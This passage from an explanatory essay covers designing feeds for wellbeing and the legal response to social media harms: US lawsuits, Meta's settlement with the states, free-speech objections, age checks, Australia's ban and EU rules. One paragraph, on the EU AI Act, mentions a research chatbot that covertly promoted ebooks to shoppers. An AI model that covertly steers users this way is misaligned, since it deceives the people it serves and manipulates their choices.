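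It is hard to pay staff for raising general wellbeing because the measures barely move, so a bonus based on them would mostly reward luck. A 2018 survey of 100,000 people found that Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking had no detectable effect on wellbeing after six months. An Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced negative social comparison by 2% but didn't change wellbeing overall.

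Narrower goals are more practical. One platform at the workshop had found that it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but that it was very difficult to improve teenagers' wellbeing in general. Meta could base part of a team's pay on reducing the unwanted sexual advances that teenagers report in its surveys, as long as someone outside the team ran the surveys.

A company can also change how it makes money. Substack, which hosts newsletters and takes a share of paid subscriptions, says it designs its feed to lead people to writers they will subscribe to, not to maximise scrolling. In *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026), Substack credits its app with nearly 800,000 paid subscriptions in six months. Paying for a newsletter is usually a more considered choice than watching another video, so subscriptions are probably a better proxy for value. They are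 still an imperfect one, because people forget to cancel newsletters they no longer read, and angry columns can attract subscribers too.

### Whether it helps to say "people"

*Value-sensitive design* is a method for building people's values into a product from the start. Designers identify everyone the product affects, including people who don't use it, find out what they consider important, and turn that into features and measurements. Deciding whom to ask is hard. To refine their list of values for recommender systems, Stray and colleagues surveyed about 40 members of an AI partnership of companies, academics and non-profits, who don't represent the full range of people these systems affect.

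The humane-technology movement has helped publicise the problem. Its best-known advocate, Tristan Harris, describes recommendation algorithms as persuasive technologies that exploit psychological weaknesses. Machidon argues that better algorithms are necessary but not enough, and wants regulation and education as well.

Designers who share these concerns often object to the word "user". Margaret S., who led design at Facebook, told colleagues in the industry that "we are designing for people", not for numbers. She gives no evidence that the wording changed any decision, and Facebook was still pursuing "teen time spent" about two years after it replaced "user" with "people".

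Her best example, which has little to do with vocabulary, is a cheerful "Year in Review" video that Facebook's software made for Eric Meyer. It appeared in his feed with a picture of his daughter, who had died that year. Facebook invited him to speak to its designers, and she says they have since avoided making assumptions about people's lives in features like this.

A company could easily test whether wording affects which features managers approve. It could give managers the same A/B test results, with half the reports referring to "people" and the other half to "users", and compare their decisions.

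### Who decides what is good for people

The strongest objection to such design is that it gives designers too much power. A company that ranks by engagement at least responds to what people do, whereas one that ranks for wellbeing has to decide what is good for billions of people who disagree about it. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension that made people feel warmer towards their political opponents but could also make them colder. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to ranking affected the beliefs they formed, for better or worse.

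No feed is neutral, because a system has to optimise something, as Stray and colleagues point out. A formula that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like is also a decision about what people should see. Somebody has to make that decision, but it does not follow that the company should.

Some researchers try to avoid judging content. Brady says his team made no claims about what is good or bad and only made feeds more representative. But preferring representative feeds is also a value judgement, and an unpopular campaigner might reasonably reject it. Chenyan Jia, who worked with Piccardi, told Northeastern Global News that because of possible "censorship concerns" they removed no posts. Yet people in the reduced group saw 91% fewer of the flagged posts, so for most readers demoting a post differed little from deleting it.

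A better approach is to let people consent to how their feeds are ranked. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a library of values that people can choose from to rerank their feeds. Their choices changed the feeds enough that AI judges could tell them from ordinary ones 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If someone asks for less outrage, the designer isn't imposing a calmer feed on them. But most people never change such settings, and the company still chooses their default.

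Letting people reverse their choice of feed also helps, provided that switching back restores what they had. On X, that would mean listing the accounts a person followed while the algorithm was on and offering to unfollow them, since those accounts otherwise stay in the feed.

If a company publishes its ranking objective, outsiders can dispute it, as they did after X released its weights. A promise to rank for "wellbeing" is too vague to dispute. People need to know the survey question and its weight, because a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question that justifies demoting what it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees say the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. However, spammers can also learn what to imitate from a published objective.

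These safeguards work best when a choice mainly affects the adult who makes it. They don't settle what a platform owes to people targeted by abuse that others choose to see, or to a child who can't judge the options. Stray and colleagues raise the harder case of a user who asks for dieting videos when the system could infer that she has an eating disorder. The company could stop recommending the videos and still let her search for them, which would limit her less than a ban. But it would first have to infer from her behaviour an illness she had never told it about.

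## What courts and lawmakers have required

US juries and judges have held social media companies liable for harming children and misleading the public, but none of the main cases rests on the idea that the companies treat people as objects. European law is broader because it restricts the manipulation of adults as well as children and lets people refuse some kinds of profiling without showing that the profiling harmed them.

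### Suing over the product instead of the posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching dieting videos on Instagram, she generally can't sue Meta as if it had made the videos. For years, judges used this rule to dismiss many such cases before trial.

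Lawyers got past Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, by suing over features the companies had built. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, two young men aged 17 and 20 had died in a high-speed car crash, and their parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. They said the filter encouraged young people to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the claim concerned Snap's own filter and didn't depend on anything users had posted.

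Feeds are harder to separate from their contents, because people keep scrolling to see the posts. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who oversees a large group of cases against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, ruled on each disputed feature separately. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and accounts that are hard to delete. But she held that Section 230 barred product-defect claims about ranking algorithms, endless feeds and the lack of default time limits, because these concern how a company publishes other people's posts.

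In the Los Angeles state court, Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they argued could lead to longer and less intentional use. Huamani (2026), in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, reports that lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly asked whether this encroached on Section 230. They have a point, because autoplay only matters if the next video is worth watching. But a company can still be responsible for a feature's design when its effect depends on content, just as a seat belt maker is responsible for a faulty buckle even though the belt only matters in a crash.

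State attorneys general could also sue Meta over its own statements, because Section 230 doesn't protect what a company itself says. A state can therefore accuse Meta of reassuring parents despite research that gave it reason not to. The states accused Meta of misleading families about how risky its apps were, which isn't quite the manipulation that Susser and colleagues describe.

The states also relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the states' claims before trial. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), she found factual disputes about deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of its under-13 users.

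### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

The "substantial factor" test helps plaintiffs when it is unclear how far an app caused the harm, as with someone who scrolls at two in the morning but may have been awake anyway. Kaley didn't have to prove that the apps were the only cause of her difficulties. But the verdict concerns one young woman, so it is little evidence of how these apps affect teenagers on average.

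MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to set the verdict aside. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July. An appeal court could still decide that the case was too close to a challenge to users' videos. That ruling would matter far more to the companies than the $6 million award, because thousands of people have brought similar claims and the same award in 2,000 cases would total $12 billion.

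In March, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta ordered the company to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer-protection law over child safety. The state had asked for about $2 billion (Reason, 2026). A judge then considered whether Meta had created a *public nuisance*, a legal term for interfering with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or public health. In August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage and to add safeguards for children. The total is now $942 million.

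According to WPLG's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. This comparison fits the harm view almost exactly, because a factory owner can be required to clean up pollution even if they care about the people it harms.

Schools have also brought claims. In May, Meta joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first school-district case due for trial in the federal courts. The next case, which involves schools in Tucson, Arizona, is due for trial in January 2027, according to *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026).

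### Meta's settlement with 47 states

The Oakland trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Tennessee, which had also taken Meta to trial, settled its claims in the same agreement. Texas made a separate deal worth about $1 billion.

The design terms apply to users under 18. The table follows the list in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

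| Feature | What Meta agreed to |
|---|---|
| Daily use | A limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift |
| Night-time use | No access from midnight to 6 am unless a parent allows it |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10 pm to 7 am, and from 8 am to 3 pm between 15 August and 15 June |
| Like and reaction counts | Hidden |
| Cosmetic-procedure filters | Banned |
| Feed | An option without personalisation |
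| Reports of harmful content | A response to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours |
| Age | Checks to identify under-18s, and to find and remove under-13s |

California says Meta's teen social media settlement bans like counts, while other accounts say it hides them by default. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, add that Meta must show "productive pause" prompts. The settlement doesn't remove infinite scroll.

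Meta has now accepted a two-hour limit that teenagers can't dismiss. Instagram's managers had once refused to turn on a break reminder automatically for new 13-year-olds, even though the teenagers could have dismissed it with a tap. Two hours is still a generous limit. By YouTube's figures, Kaley averaged 29 minutes a day on its service over five years, so the same cap there would have affected her only on days when she used it far more than usual.

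Meta is guaranteed to pay about $12 billion of the money over ten years. At its third-quarter rate, it earns each year's $1.2 billion from advertising in less than two days. The other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting equivalent rules and comparable payments. If they do, Meta's night-time block will run from 10 pm to 7 am. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes the stricter time limit as 60 minutes per platform and 120 minutes in total. A teenager could therefore still spend two hours on Meta's platforms by dividing the time equally between Instagram and Facebook, but could not spend both hours on Instagram.

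*Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on the day the states announced it. It took effect on 27 August and, according to PPC Land (2026), gave Meta six months to make many of the product changes, so those are due by late February 2027. Swift (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal*, reported that two days after approval the other three companies still hadn't said whether they would match the terms.

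An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, with access to its data, staff and internal documents. Meta must respond to any serious weakness with a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. JURIST reports that the public will see summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports would probably stay confidential, so parents wouldn't be able to judge the data for themselves.

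Another term, which could matter to users of any age, bars Meta from making further false or misleading statements about its safety features. Meta would risk breaching it by announcing that more than 90% of teenagers kept a reminder on without mentioning how few had ever set it.

Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement with Meta. Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts" and promised to pursue Meta in court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). New Mexico's attorney general said the settlement leaves out child protections his state had already won at trial, according to Fortune's *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

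Some critics object instead to the business model. The Center for Digital Democracy, a US campaign group, says that Meta can remove like counts but won't remove "the reason it built them". The privacy group EPIC also wants action on the data practices behind the harm. Both are right that the settlement changes little about these practices. Within a two-hour limit, Meta can still predict what a 15-year-old will do, use those predictions to rank her feed, and sell advertising between the posts.

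Because Meta admitted no wrongdoing, the settlement doesn't establish that Meta's designs were unlawful. By its terms, the settlement sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. It gives individuals no new right to sue if Meta breaks it, but existing claims by individuals and schools continue.

The states' method of counting violations was also open to question. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, draws on Meta's filing to argue that the states treated use itself as proof of deception. It says they counted teenagers whose daily use in a given month exceeded a threshold as low as half an hour, without showing that any particular teenager had seen or believed Meta's statements. Total time on Instagram doesn't by itself show harm, as the states assumed on this account, or value, as Zuckerberg assumes.

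### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech, and the Supreme Court has held that it can protect a platform's choices about what to include in a feed. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the states used their settlement with Meta to get around these limits. He calls this *jawboning*, which means officials pressuring a company to restrict speech that they couldn't lawfully restrict themselves. He doubts that Meta's agreement was really voluntary, because the company had said it could be liable for up to $1.4 trillion.

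Some terms of the Meta settlement concern speech directly. Meta must reduce teenagers' exposure to "age inappropriate content", which includes gambling and "risky stunts". Kosseff worries that rules about eating disorders and drugs could also block material that helps people recover. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports a similar concern from Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology about material on LGBTQ+ identity and reproductive health.

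One reply to the complaint made on Meta's behalf is that Meta can agree to whatever it likes. Every defendant who settles does so under the threat of losing, and if that made settlements invalid, states could hardly settle with a media company. This reply doesn't address the complaint made on behalf of teenagers who want to read something and took no part in the negotiations. Ruane told Jackson that even users censored under the settlement may have no legal way to challenge it.

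The objection is much weaker against limits on notifications or night-time use, which apply regardless of a post's content. Meta can hold a message until after school without deciding whether it is suitable. But a midnight block still restricts speech to some extent, because it stops a teenager from reading the news as well as from watching stunts.

In 2024, California and New York passed laws against giving minors what they call "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Broadly, these are feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as searches and accounts the user has chosen to follow. New York's law also requires a parent's consent for notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 am. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

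These state laws go further than the settlement, which gives a teenager a personalised feed unless she switches it off, because they allow one only if a parent agrees. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that making the alternative feed optional was unfortunate, because few people change their settings. She also thinks a chronological feed is a poor alternative, and would have preferred one that teenagers could build from topics and people they had chosen.

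In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked California's rule on like counts while the case continued, finding that the state could protect minors in a less restrictive way. Kosseff cites this as evidence that the states couldn't have imposed the same term on Meta. But the court declined to block the main restrictions on personalised feeds. Its decision was preliminary, and rulings elsewhere on similar laws have been mixed.

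In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court protected feeds that express a platform's own standards, but left open whether feeds that respond solely to how users behave are also protected. Companies usually defend their feeds by saying that the feeds only give people what they choose. The more convincing that defence is, the harder it is for a company to argue that its feed is protected speech expressing its own views.

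### Age checks and ways round them

To apply any rule for children, platforms must know which users are children. Within a year, Meta must be able to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy. Kosseff objects that this means collecting information about everyone, which threatens anonymous use of the internet. Reason made the same objection to New Mexico's demands, which also included limits on encrypted messages.

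The settlement contains privacy protections, including measures meant to minimise the data that Meta collects. A company can estimate people's ages from behaviour it already records, so most adults might never have to show identification. AEI notes that the settlement's definition of teenagers includes people whom Meta predicts to be teenagers. But this definition gives Meta a legal reason to make another guess about the woman on the bus. If Meta wrongly decides that she is 16, she may have to hand over more information to regain her evening access.

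Teenagers will also look for ways round the limits. A law expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) said that Meta has agreed to look for suspected second accounts, but thought a determined teenager could still get past the controls. The Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers had similar worries. But a rule can be useful without stopping everyone. If the aim is more sleep, a block that four teenagers in five accept is a large change from a reminder that almost nobody switches on.

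General limits could also work better than individual ones, since many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied stayed on Instagram because their friends did. A girl who puts her phone away at midnight may miss a conversation, but not if the app is also closed to all her friends. They could all move to TikTok or Snapchat, though, so the terms for rival companies matter to teenagers as well as to the states' budgets. Meta (2026) says that the protections will be fully effective only if its competitors adopt them. That is probably true, and adoption by competitors would also keep Meta from losing teenagers to them.

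Australia has gone furthest in restricting children's use of social media. Since 10 December 2025, it has required major platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Parents can't consent to an exception, so the law applies to whole groups of friends at once.

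In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only around two million people aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. The figure is good evidence that companies can find large numbers of young users when they have to, but it doesn't measure how many of those users opened new accounts, borrowed a parent's or kept watching videos without logging in.

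It is even harder to tell whether the ban has made children better off. It began across Australia on the same day, so there is no unaffected group of Australian under-16s for comparison. Researchers could compare people just under 16 with those just over, but many are friends, so a 16-year-old may also use Instagram less once classmates have left. Researchers would also need good measurements from before the ban and from similar countries, and would have to look at what children lost as well as how they slept. An isolated teenager who found support online may be worse off even if children are better off on average.

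### Europe's rules on manipulation and profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms operate, without requiring a harmed user to win a lawsuit first. The European Commission can fine the largest services up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Five of the Act's rules directly concern feeds and adverts.

| Subject | What platforms must do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
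| Deceptive design | Not use an interface to deceive or manipulate people, or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions | All users |
| Recommender transparency | Explain in plain language which factors matter most in recommendations, and why | All users |
| A feed without profiling | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling | Users of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
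| Adverts and sensitive data | Not target adverts by profiling people on subjects such as health, religion or sexual orientation | All users |
| Adverts to minors | Not target adverts by profiling someone they are reasonably certain is a minor | Minors |

Under the Act, platforms don't have to collect extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor. This avoids some intrusion on privacy, but it also means a company can show profiled adverts to a 15-year-old if it has no good evidence of her age.

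The rule on deceptive design comes close to the manipulation view, and a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. But the rule doesn't apply to practices already covered by the EU's older consumer and data-protection laws, which narrows it considerably. The transparency rule doesn't require platforms to disclose exact weights. X could explain that predicted replies count for a lot without disclosing that they count ten times as much as likes.

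A feed without profiling can still rank posts by engagement. For example, a platform could show everyone in Belgium the posts that draw the most replies there. Offering such a feed also does little good if people's choice of it doesn't last. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling easy to choose and to keep it on when people reopened the app.

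The European Commission has applied the Digital Services Act to more than children's accounts. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a TikTok Lite scheme that gave people points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching videos and completing other tasks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for deceptive design, because its paid blue ticks misled people about who had been verified. The decision did not concern how long people spend on X.

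The main case on addictive design is against TikTok. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act. It said TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks to its users' wellbeing, including that of minors and vulnerable adults, and that people could too easily dismiss its screen-time tools. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings, and can respond to them or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission has also been investigating Meta over addictive design since May 2024.

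This case is based on the risk of harm, much as Graff recommends. The Commission doesn't need to prove that TikTok intended to keep anybody awake, or that a particular person lost sleep. The case also covers the features that Gonzalez Rogers had excluded from many of the American product-defect claims.

The EU's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulation outright. For the ban on manipulative techniques to apply, a system must meet all of these conditions:

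1. It uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They lead someone to a decision that person wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Salvi and colleagues' shopping chatbot, which covertly promoted ebooks, might meet the first three conditions. It would almost certainly fail the fourth, since choosing the wrong free ebook isn't a significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to apply to a chatbot that used the same methods to sell someone an unaffordable loan. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm. Ordinary persuasion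 by advert or feed will therefore usually remain legal.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, deceptive interfaces and unfair personalisation under consumer law. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, so the act won't give users enforceable rights soon.

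### What protects adults

If the nurse loses an hour of sleep every night to autoplay, she has very little recourse under American law. She could sue for negligence, as Kaley did, but Kaley was six when she started using YouTube. The companies would tell a jury that the nurse is an adult who knew what autoplay did and could have turned it off. Neither the settlement's time limits nor the state laws on addictive feeds apply to her.

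American law protects adults better when a company tricks them out of money than when it keeps them watching. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Unlike watch time, a subscription leaves a clear record of what the customer lost.

Lawmakers have also begun to protect adults when prices are personalised. Since November 2025 New York has required many businesses to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. EU law likewise requires traders to disclose when automated decisions have personalised a price. New York's notice would at least give the business traveller who pays $20 more for headphones a reason to look elsewhere, but shoppers may ignore it once they have seen it on everything. New York's law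 also wouldn't cover the Federal Trade Commission's hypothetical new parent, who sees the expensive thermometers first, because the shop changes the order of the products and not their prices.

Adults in the EU have an older and stronger right under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Anyone can object to the use of their personal data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must stop. The person doesn't have to give a reason or prove harm. California lets people opt out of some sharing of their data for targeted adverts but, as in the EU, they have to make the request themselves.

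These rights to refuse are the closest the law comes to the objectification view. O'Neill's test requires that people be able to refuse, and a right to object gives them that power whether or not the use would have hurt them. This power is limited, since a company can still show adverts to someone who refuses profiling. Lawmakers were also mostly concerned with privacy and control over data, which someone can value without ever having felt like an object.

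There is a reasonable case for leaving adults more freedom than children, because an adult is entitled to watch videos until two in the morning. But that is a poor reason to deny help to adults who, like many of Allcott and colleagues' participants, want to stop. Lawmakers could require platforms to let adults set themselves limits that are hard to undo, as some countries let gamblers exclude themselves from betting sites. Meta already has to build a two-hour limit that a teenager can't lift, and it could offer the same limit to any adult who asks.
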